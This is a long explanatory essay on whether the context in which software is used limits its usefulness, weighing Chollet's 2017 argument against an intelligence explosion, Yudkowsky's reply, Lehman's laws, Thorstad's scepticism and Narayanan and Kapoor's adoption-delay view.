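# Is the usefulness of software limited by the context in which it is used, and what would that mean for an AI takeoff?

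## The claim that context limits what software can do

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote that software in general is "just one cog in a bigger process", meaning our economies and our lives. He argued that this context "puts a hard limit on the maximum potential usefulness of software". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1998 coined the term "seed AI" for a system that designs better AI systems, quoted and disputed the passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. The institute, known as MIRI, is a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI.

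If Chollet is right, AI systems could become far more capable within a few years while the economy kept changing slowly, because everything around the software would hold it back. Many people who build AI disagree. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, urged governments to prepare for a sudden acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

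### Capability and usefulness

Suppose a hospital needs nurses for 100 shifts tomorrow and has 80 nurses able to work. A manager draws up the rota by hand and fills only 72 shifts because of clashes and oversights. Perfect scheduling software would fill 80, and so would software a thousand times as capable. Better scheduling can fill at most eight more shifts, and the other twenty stay empty because there is nobody to work them.

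*Capability* means what a system can do on a task when it has the inputs and access the task needs. *Usefulness* means the value that people or organisations get from using the system. The *context of application* is everything outside the software that its value depends on, including people, data, equipment, organisations, laws, demand and the physical world. In the hospital, capability can rise indefinitely, but the supply of nurses, which is part of the context, limits usefulness to eight shifts.

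Software engineering had a version of this idea decades before Chollet. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, classified programs by their relation to the environment in which they run. An S-program, such as a routine that sorts a list, is correct if it meets its formal specification. A P-program deals with a real-world problem that its specification can only approximate. An E-program ("embedded") automates a human or social activity and changes that activity by running. In Lehman's words, such a program "has become a part of the world it models" (quoted in Colyer, 2020). The hospital scheduler is an E-program because once nurses learn how it hands out night shifts, they file their requests differently, which changes the data it works from.

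Lehman's first law, which Rickard (2021) reprints in *Laws of Software Evolution*, holds that a program reflecting some outside reality "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively less useful". In *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution*, Lehman and Ramil later explained why unchanged code can lose value. Every specification leaves out features of the world that do not matter at the time. If the world changes and one of those features starts to matter, software that was acceptable may no longer be. Lehman put maintenance, by which he meant every change after the first version, at about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977.

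Lehman drew his laws from a narrow base, IBM's programming work, and they support a much weaker claim than Chollet's. A program keeps its value if someone keeps adapting it, so the first law describes recurring work. The laws also don't specify who must do that work. Lehman thought that engineers could always divide an embedded program further until every module was an S-program. An AI system that wrote such modules flawlessly would take over much of the labour, though it would still have to find out that the ward had changed. An earlier paper, *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976), is hard to reconcile with the idea that context sets a fixed limit. It describes large programs as evolving through "mutually stimulating changes" in what the system can do and how people use it. On that account, new capability creates new uses, and the context grows along with the software.

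### The intelligence explosion

The idea Chollet was attacking goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

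*Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in Good's argument, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help more. A *software intelligence explosion* is the special case in which better algorithms alone drive the acceleration while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI moves from roughly human level to far greater capability or impact. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) expected takeoff to go "fairly rapidly". Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes a fast takeoff as one lasting a year, months or even days.

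There is now evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the essay *Iron Makes Iron*. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The finding concerns the models' capability on well-specified tasks, which are close to Lehman's S-programs. Doubling the rate of progress on such tasks need not double the value that anyone gets from the models.

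Context could weaken Good's argument in two places. It could limit the self-improvement loop itself, since designing an AI system takes chips, electricity, data and time for experiments as well as thought. It could also limit how much a very intelligent machine changes the world. The philosopher Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as a claim about intelligence, in which artificial agents become able to improve their own intelligence, which then grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Someone could accept that hypothesis and still agree with Chollet that context limits usefulness.

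### Three versions of the claim

"Context limits usefulness" can mean at least three things, and the hospital can illustrate each of them.

A *hard ceiling* is a limit on usefulness that no gain in capability can raise. Chollet's claim, as worded, is that context sets a hard ceiling. For a program that only assigns 80 nurses to shifts, 80 filled shifts is a hard ceiling.

A *removable bottleneck* is a scarce input that limits output now but that somebody can expand, replace or automate. The hospital might train more nurses, or a program with a wider remit might take over their paperwork, so that 80 nurses could do the work of 100. Whether an input is a ceiling therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the software's job, and general-purpose AI has a much wider job than a scheduler. The research group Forethought treats training data as a removable bottleneck. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t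 prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Economists use the term *weak link* for a task that production cannot do without, and the dispute is often over whether a given weak link is removable.

An *adoption delay* is the time it takes for an existing capability to come into wide and productive use. The hospital buys the scheduler, spends a year connecting it to the payroll system and another persuading ward managers to trust it, and then gets the same eight shifts it would have gained without the delay.

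| Version | Pace of AI research | Economic growth | Power of a single AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Rises to a maximum speed; more capable AI researchers add nothing beyond it | A one-off gain in output, after which growth depends on the other inputs | Stays within what its surroundings permit, however capable the system is |
| Removable bottleneck | Modest gains until laboratories expand or automate the scarce input, then faster progress until the next shortage | Weak at first, with acceleration as the bottlenecks go | Small until the system or its owner obtains the missing input |
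| Adoption delay | Little affected, because AI laboratories are the first users of their own models | The full gain, spread over years or decades | Possibly great from the start, since one system does not need the whole economy to adopt it |

The bottom row is the least reassuring for anyone who hopes slow adoption will keep AI safe or manageable. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does not slow a laboratory that uses a new model the week it finishes training. According to Stan, the Anthropic data that Chan and colleagues cite show AI's share of approved code rising from low single digits in January 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did under only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Most industries adopt new technology much more slowly.

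Different versions of the claim can hold in different fields at once. Drug development might face a bottleneck in clinical trials while accountancy faces only a delay. The distinction between a bottleneck and a ceiling also depends on the period considered, since a bottleneck that takes forty years to remove is effectively a ceiling for the next ten.

### Why the existence of a limit settles little

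Nobody in this dispute thinks software can become infinitely useful. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky grants that even the smartest possible mind could not expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms. But he argues that these limits would not make it harmless, just as a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite. He also argues that proving a task requires some experience or data does not prove that it requires a lot, or enough to slow things down much.

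In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Chollet imagined a device that measures its acceleration and uses an engine to add more in proportion. It will never reach infinite speed, because air friction will hold it to some top speed. Without air, something else will limit it, perhaps the speed of light. Chollet offered this as intuition and said it was not a proof. But the two limits in his example are very far apart. Air friction holds a skydiver to roughly 55 metres a second, and light travels more than five million times faster. If only the speed of light limited the device, its acceleration would be, for practical purposes, an explosion.

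The important quantity is headroom, the distance between present usefulness and the limit. The hospital has 11% headroom, from 72 shifts to 80. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with no new physical experiments, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, while processors a thousand times as fast might speed it up at most fivefold. In both guesses, bottlenecks waste most of the gain, but a fiftyfold speedup would still fit half a century of progress into a year. Naam, on the other side, also expects AI to advance very quickly, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

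Past trends are a poor guide to headroom. Chollet's essay observed that the numbers of programmers and transistors had grown exponentially for decades, yet computers were only incrementally more useful than in 2012, 2002 or 1992. A critic in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* called this subjective and added that any good is worth less to people the more of it they have, so that exponential gains in performance would feel like linear gains in usefulness. The critic's explanation involves no ceiling at all, as a little algebra makes clear. Write C for capability and U for usefulness, and suppose that

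U = a × log₂(C).

Every doubling of capability then adds the same amount, a, to usefulness. If capability doubles every two years, usefulness climbs by a every two years for as long as the doubling lasts. A hard ceiling has a different form, for instance

U = M × C / (C + k),

where M is the ceiling and k is the capability at which usefulness reaches half of it. At nine times k, usefulness stands at 90% of M, and further gains in capability can add only the last tenth. But when C is far below k, usefulness nearly doubles with every doubling of capability, and an observer would see no sign of a ceiling. Slow growth in usefulness therefore does not establish a limit, and fast growth does not rule one out.

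Yudkowsky argues from history that smart agents often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing and did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. This is good evidence that people can remove bottlenecks, but it gives no reason to think that the next ones will be removed within months, since removing the earlier ones took eight centuries.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

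Low productivity growth in a given year fits all three versions equally well. To tell them apart, we need cases where capability rises sharply while the context stays the same, or where the context changes but the software doesn't.

Philosophical argument can test whether Chollet's conclusion follows from his premises, but it cannot produce a numerical estimate. Economic models can estimate how much total output would rise if software did some tasks at almost no cost while others stayed scarce, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions about how easily one kind of work can replace another. The history of electricity and computers shows how long earlier technologies took to bring economic benefits, and whether they eventually did. That history is a limited guide to AI because an AI system might help redesign the factory around it, which a dynamo could not do.

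Controlled experiments give AI tools to some workers or firms and withhold them from others. They isolate the tool's effect within today's jobs and organisations, usually over weeks or months, and cannot show what happens once firms have reorganised around it. Two kinds of capability test are useful, self-contained problems that supply the context in advance and real pieces of work in which the system must find the context or cope with it. The gap between a model's scores on the two is a rough measure of how much context limits the model's performance, and repeating both tests as models improve shows whether the gap is closing. Records of deployed AI, such as figures for use, output and productivity, come closest to measuring usefulness itself. However, they arrive late and mix the effect of AI with everything else that happened in the economy that year.

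## The argument from how intelligence depends on its surroundings

Chollet argued by analogy that context limits software just as "our environment puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be". His argument about software is therefore only as strong as his argument about intelligence. MIRI's reply reprints most of the argument about intelligence, and Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reproduces Chollet's own summary of it, which has six premises.

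1. Intelligence is situational. A brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.
2. There is no such thing as general intelligence, because by the "no free lunch" theorem no problem-solver beats random chance across all possible problems.
3. Exceptional intelligence does not bring exceptional power. People with very high IQs do not take over the world.
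4. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and no individual could.
5. When one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.
6. Science improves itself recursively, yet it progresses only linearly while it consumes exponentially growing resources.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line. He set out to judge its arguments, not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, so even if all his objections are right, they don't show that one is likely.

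### Brains, bodies and environments

Chollet imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain is built for a body with hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He also wrote that feral children, who grow up without human culture, can no longer acquire language when they return to it.

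Yudkowsky agreed that minds need suitable surroundings and said he knew of no major technical writer who denied it. But some minds cope with a far wider range of surroundings than others. People have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do. Adults at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, much as they learn to fly aircraft, though they didn't evolve to do either. As for feral children, human infants have always had company, so there was no selection for brains that develop without it. We can't infer from this how much information the company supplies, or whether an engineer could design a mind that needs less of it.

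The comparison with chimpanzees is the harder problem for Chollet. A chimpanzee's brain is also part of a broader system and limited by its environment, yet humans became vastly more capable on the same planet. A defender of Chollet could answer that the two species don't share the relevant environment, since human children grow up among schools and books. But people made the schools and books, and a chimpanzee raised in a human household still doesn't learn to read. A mind that can alter its surroundings may therefore change the limits they place on it.

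Chollet also made the stronger claim that the environment, rather than the brain, is the current bottleneck. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. This might be true, but the octopus and the feral children are not evidence for or against it, because it is a claim about which input is scarce today.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

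Three coin flips have eight possible sequences. Anyone who sees the first two flips and guesses the third will be right in exactly four of the eight, whatever method they use. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result. If every possible problem counts equally, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average, and none beats chance.

Yudkowsky's objection is to the "if". Counting every sequence equally describes a world without patterns, in which a thousand heads in a row leave tails exactly as likely as heads on the next flip. Nobody lives in such a world. He illustrated the difference with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for learning about a coin that may be biased. Suppose that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance θ of landing heads, and that at the start every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads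 on the next flip is

P(heads) = ∫ θ^(M+1) (1 − θ)^N dθ ÷ ∫ θ^M (1 − θ)^N dθ = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Before any flips the rule gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds.

Yudkowsky compared this rule with one that always gives heads a 73% chance and one that always gives it 50%. A standard score for such forecasts adds log₂(1/p) bits for each flip, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the side that came up. Lower totals are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores exactly one bit per flip. The totals below are for 1,000 flips in which heads comes up in the expected proportion.

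| Forecasting rule | Fair coin | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 | 372 |

On the fair coin, Laplace's rule does worse than the forecaster who always answers 50%, but only by 5 bits in 1,000. On the 73% coin it nearly matches the rule built for that coin, and on the 7% coin it does far better than either of the other two methods.

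More general methods exist. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the estimate from Laplace's rule stays close to 50% forever, while a person soon spots the pattern. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that nobody could actually run, considers every computer program that might have produced the sequence and gives more weight to shorter programs. It would learn any pattern that a short program can generate, including many that people would miss. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem does not imply that humans are the most general learners. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* argued that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this universe, even if it was helpless in a random one.

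The theorem gives Chollet almost no support. He also observed that the AI systems of 2017 were very narrow and could play Go or sort images into categories but do little else. That was true then, but it does not describe today's language models.

The coin example makes the general learner look better than it should in one respect, because coin flips are quick. Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to estimate the bias of the 73% coin closely. That takes a few minutes with a coin, but it would take years if each observation were a patient whom doctors had to follow after surgery. A better learning method needs fewer observations, but it cannot shorten the time each one takes.

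### Exceptional people and exceptional machines

Chollet argued that if intelligence conferred power, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve the great open problems and take over the world, but they don't. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who had expected to dislike the essay, agreed with this part of it. He wrote that some individuals have changed the course of history, but usually not through intelligence alone. He mentioned William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who achieved little as an adult.

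Yudkowsky replied that people differ very little compared with the differences that are possible. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and it probably contained no complex new machinery. If a mental adaptation needs ten genetic parts and half the population carries each part, all ten come together in about one person in a thousand (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024), which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex adaptations therefore tend to be common to a whole species, and geniuses have much the same machinery as everyone else.

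His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It started with the rules but no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human player. No person could rediscover centuries of Go strategy alone and then beat the world's best. Anyone who had relied on the best human players to estimate how well Go can be played would have guessed far too low.

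However, a board game is close to the ideal case for this reply. The rules of Go fit on a page, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, and nobody disputes who has won. AlphaGo Zero's entire context fitted inside the machine, so it could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside it. Yudkowsky remarked that civilisation also taught itself by a sort of self-play, since we did not learn from aliens. But civilisation learned from real harvests, diseases and metals over thousands of years, and no simulator reproduces all of these.

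His other example has the same problem. In the internet match Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated through a forum and had four chess masters to lead them. The match is good evidence that extra people add little to a single hard decision, but building a chip factory involves thousands of different jobs, and one brilliant person can't do them all.

The philosopher David Chalmers had reached the opposite conclusion from Chollet's by considering a single genius, Alan Turing. As *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) recounts, Chalmers observed that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. He took this as support for the thesis that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad objected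 that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot establish a rule for everything that comes later. Chollet's argument has a similar weakness, because both men extrapolated from the narrow range of human ability to machines far outside it.

Barak suggested that AI could speed up scientific discovery without being a genius, if someone could simulate average humans in greater numbers and at higher speed. This would be true even if Chollet were entirely right about people with high IQs.

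### Knowledge outside the brain

Most human knowledge clearly lies outside any single brain. Nobody could make a computer alone from ore and sand. Chollet inferred that because AI takes countless people a long time to create, no future AI will be able to design one greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

Yudkowsky pointed out that this inference assumes that where civilisation has worked hard on a problem and reached a certain level, no single agent can go much further. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, was already a counterexample. Chollet would have to explain why designing AI differs from playing chess. A plausible explanation is that designing AI takes chips, electricity and experiments, but then the argument depends on bottlenecks, and the fact that knowledge is spread across civilisation adds little.

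That fact may even count against Chollet, because software can read books and websites. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked, rhetorically, whether an AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and developers have since trained language models on a large share of the public web. He also noted that every new human has to start learning from scratch, whereas a company can copy a trained model. A model cannot get knowledge by reading if nobody has written it down, such as which ward manager will accept a late change to the rota. But the amount of such knowledge differs greatly between jobs, so it does not set a general limit.

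### Bottlenecks and the thousandfold researcher

Even if one part of a system can improve itself recursively, Chollet wrote, other parts will "inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". The arithmetic behind this is not in dispute. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, Thorstad notes, the whole process can become only ten times faster. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

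1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Chollet also wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling and answered with the guesses already described, a 50-fold gain from thinking 1,000 times faster and at most a fivefold gain from processors 1,000 times as fast. Under the formula, thinking must take up about 98% of research time to give the 50-fold gain, and computing about 80% to give the fivefold gain. These shares total more than 100%, so they cannot both be right if thinking and computing don't overlap. If computing did take 80% of the time, even infinitely fast thinking could speed up research by only a quarter.

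Yudkowsky could answer that researchers can change how they work. He supposed that his accelerated researchers would run smaller experiments that finish sooner and use less computing power. They would in effect replace some computing with thought, which the formula does not allow because its shares are fixed. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, and neither man offered data on that.

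Chollet also lists coordination as a bottleneck, arguing that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. He later told Fridman that as a field grows, scientists spend more effort communicating with one another, newcomers have more to learn, and the remaining experiments cost more. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies the same idea to today's AI laboratories and predicts that they will lose more effort to friction and repetition as they put more computing power and AI agents to work on a problem. Yudkowsky asked why the coordination argument doesn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He took the growth of human ancestors' brains over the past few million years as evidence that each addition to brain size had brought increasing returns. His reply fairly answers Chollet's point about brains but has little bearing on laboratories.

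The two also disagreed about whether self-improving systems can grow exponentially. Chollet listed several systems whose gains help them make further gains, including empires, personal investments and robots that build better robots. He wrote that in practice such systems show "linear or sigmoidal improvement", which means they follow a straight line or an S-shaped curve that levels off. He claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant percentage in each period. Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world GDP refutes this. He added that some feedback loops, such as neutrons multiplying in a nuclear weapon, run much faster than others.

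Yudkowsky is right on the literal claim. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year over recent decades, which doubles it about every 23 years. But the number of workers, their schooling, the stock of machinery and the supply of energy all grew over the same period, so world output is a poor guide to what happens when a single input grows much faster than the others. The record shows that an economy can keep growing exponentially when people expand many inputs together, but not that a vast increase in intelligence would make the rest of the economy grow as fast. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2% a year, Thorstad calculates, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

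### Whether science progresses linearly

Chollet's main empirical case is science, which he considers possibly the closest thing we can observe to a self-improving AI. He wrote that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine has improved linearly for decades on nearly every measure. He told Fridman that people who see exponential progress are counting papers and patents, which mainly reflect the number of scientists. He preferred work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past century or so. If the output of science were growing exponentially, the total significance of each decade's discoveries should rise. According to Chollet, it has stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine.

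Ratings of significance are a doubtful measure of growth. If experts judge each discovery against what people knew at the time, a discovery that improves our abilities by 10% would get the same rating in 1920 as in 1980, although 10% of a larger total is a larger gain. A graph of the ratings would then be flat even if progress were exponential. The slow gains that Chollet saw in the usefulness of computers are ambiguous in the same way.

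Chollet's explanation of the flat graph also weakens the case for a ceiling. He told Fridman that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear because the scientific community expects it to be linear. If investment falls and progress slows, easier discoveries become available and somebody makes them. On this account, the steady pace partly reflects how much people choose to invest, and a society that invested far more could progress faster, though each further advance would cost more.

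Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science has progressed linearly in recent history. He blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. This is one of the weakest parts of his reply, because he gave no evidence for it and research has become less productive in fields with very different institutions. Thorstad gives several examples. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Tighter regulation might explain some of the fall in drug approvals, but not the pattern across fields.

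Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Research slows down partly because researchers have to master a large body of existing knowledge, and he concedes that AI would be better at this than people. But the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research, so AI researchers would face the same problem.

Barak disagreed with Chollet here. He thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists keep turning discoveries into tools for making more discoveries. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. He offered no measurements, but the history of computer chips suggests how he and Chollet could each be partly right. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, according to a review that Thorstad cites. Engineers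 still doubled the capacity of chips about every two years, because companies put ever more labour and capital into research as discoveries became harder. AI could keep research accelerating if it added research effort faster than the problems became harder.

Mathematics no longer fits the picture Chollet gave in 2017, when he wrote that it was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on an AI system that took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians need no laboratory, patients or raw materials, so very little outside the software can limit an AI mathematician. In this field, at least, the supply of capable minds was a significant bottleneck. Sciences that depend on slow or costly experiments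 may not advance as quickly.

### How much acceleration an explosion needs

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the subsequent growth that the singularity hypothesis requires. Its defenders usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than an average person. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so many of them assume hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

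Curves like this have misled people before, because an S-shaped curve can look hyperbolic for a long time before growth slows. Thorstad recalls that in 1960, von Foerster and colleagues projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if its hyperbolic growth continued. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced, at best, linear gains in performance. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results are less discouraging than they look, because both games use the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and 800 points to about a hundred to one. So when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds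 against a fixed opponent improve exponentially. Thorstad reasonably invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, but the trend he cites does not by itself show that returns are poor.

A more recent mathematical analysis, Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), supports part of Thorstad's scepticism. It concludes that growth approaching infinity by a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models implied. Such growth requires the time for each trip around the self-improvement loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, so any step with a minimum duration, such as a physical experiment that every new generation of AI had to wait for, would rule it out. But the paper also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential without approaching infinity by a fixed date. Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have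 not produced strong enough evidence for so extreme a claim, though he does not call an explosion physically impossible. A much smaller acceleration could pass most of his tests.

### What Chollet has argued since 2017

Chollet soon defined intelligence more precisely. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) seeks a way to compare AI systems with one another and with people. In Thorstad's summary, it defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Under this definition, one system can be more general than another, as Yudkowsky had argued. The definition also led to the ARC tests, puzzles that require a system to work out unfamiliar rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

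Chollet's recent scepticism is mostly about how to build AI. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) told a workshop that large-scale pretraining, the first and most data-intensive stage of building a language model, had "plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that just enlarging models has reached its limits and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. The article also reports that his laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build such systems to accelerate scientific progress.

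In March 2026 Chollet discussed that work in a podcast interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to a published summary, he predicted artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as early as 2030, perhaps as a program of fewer than 10,000 lines that draws on a large store of knowledge. The summary also describes Ndea's goal as a system that improves itself without human involvement. A small program that relies on a large store of knowledge fits his earlier view that most intelligence lies outside the brain, but self-improvement without people is harder to reconcile with his claim that only civilisation as a whole can design better AI.

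Chollet has also proposed a limit on intelligence itself. In a post that Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, and he thinks human intelligence is already fairly close to the bound. He expects machines to have greater speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

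Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them roughly seven at a time. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, processes thousands of interactions at once, and it solved a problem that scientists with supercomputers had failed to solve for decades. Towell also uses the no-free-lunch theorem against Chollet, arguing that human intelligence can be near its best only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. As in 2017, the theorem proves little about the problems that actually arise, and AlphaFold is the better argument. In any case, a limit on how efficiently a mind learns does not limit its usefulness, because a system that learned no more efficiently than a person could still run a thousand times faster and in a million copies.

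In 2021 Chollet predicted that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. By September 2026 he was saying that this looked "obvious by the day", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026). The prediction does not contradict his essay, because he compared it with the way ordinary companies had become technology companies. Walmart and FedEx depend on software in almost everything they do, but they still need shops, warehouses and lorries.

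### The version of the claim that survives

The no-free-lunch theorem and the modest power of geniuses give no reason to expect a limit close to present abilities. Minds do depend on their surroundings, and civilisation holds most of our knowledge, but software can read much of that knowledge and a capable agent can change its surroundings. The argument from bottlenecks is the strongest part of the essay. The claim that science progresses linearly is true only in a weaker form, which is that new discoveries in a field tend to take increasing effort.

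The part of the argument that survives supports a removable bottleneck. To establish a hard ceiling, Chollet would have to identify an input that software needs to be useful and that no gain in capability could expand, replace or use more sparingly. Apart from distant physical limits such as the speed of light, he has not named one, and he did not estimate how tight the bottlenecks are. Yudkowsky suggested as a counterexample an agent that designs its own biological machinery and so needs little from the human economy, though he did not show that anyone could build it. Chollet's essay does not support an adoption delay either, because it is about what software could ever achieve, not how long people take to use it.

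## The argument that adoption, not invention, sets the pace

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for an adoption delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They argue that an invention does little for the economy until somebody turns it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Faster invention does not make these later steps equally fast.

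*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. Readers sometimes mistake this for a prediction that AI will stop improving. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which they found strange, because a weak new model doesn't support their view any more than a breakthrough undermines it. They also expect the effects to be large. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the podcaster Yascha Mounk asked Narayanan why anyone would call something on the scale of electricity normal. Narayanan's answer was mostly about timing. He expects the transformation to take decades, not months or years.

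### Four stages, with law as the example

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from discovery to economic effect into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

| Stage | Example in law | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A language model passes the bar exam | Computing power, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | A company sells a tool that drafts court filings | Errors are costly, quality is hard to measure, and much professional knowledge is unwritten |
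| Individual adoption | A lawyer learns what to delegate and what to check | People change their habits slowly |
| Organisational and legal change | Courts and regulators change who may give legal advice and how cases run | Coordination, politics and the pace of human decisions |

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage a different measure. Benchmarks track methods, so a high benchmark score is evidence about the first stage only. "Uplift studies", which test a tool with professionals in realistic conditions, track products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the final stage.

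GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and gives little weight to skills that are hard to test on a computer. Software that sorts enquiries by area of law is easy to check because each enquiry has a right answer, whereas two good lawyers can disagree about how to argue a case. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automating the tasks that are hardest to evaluate would change the profession most.

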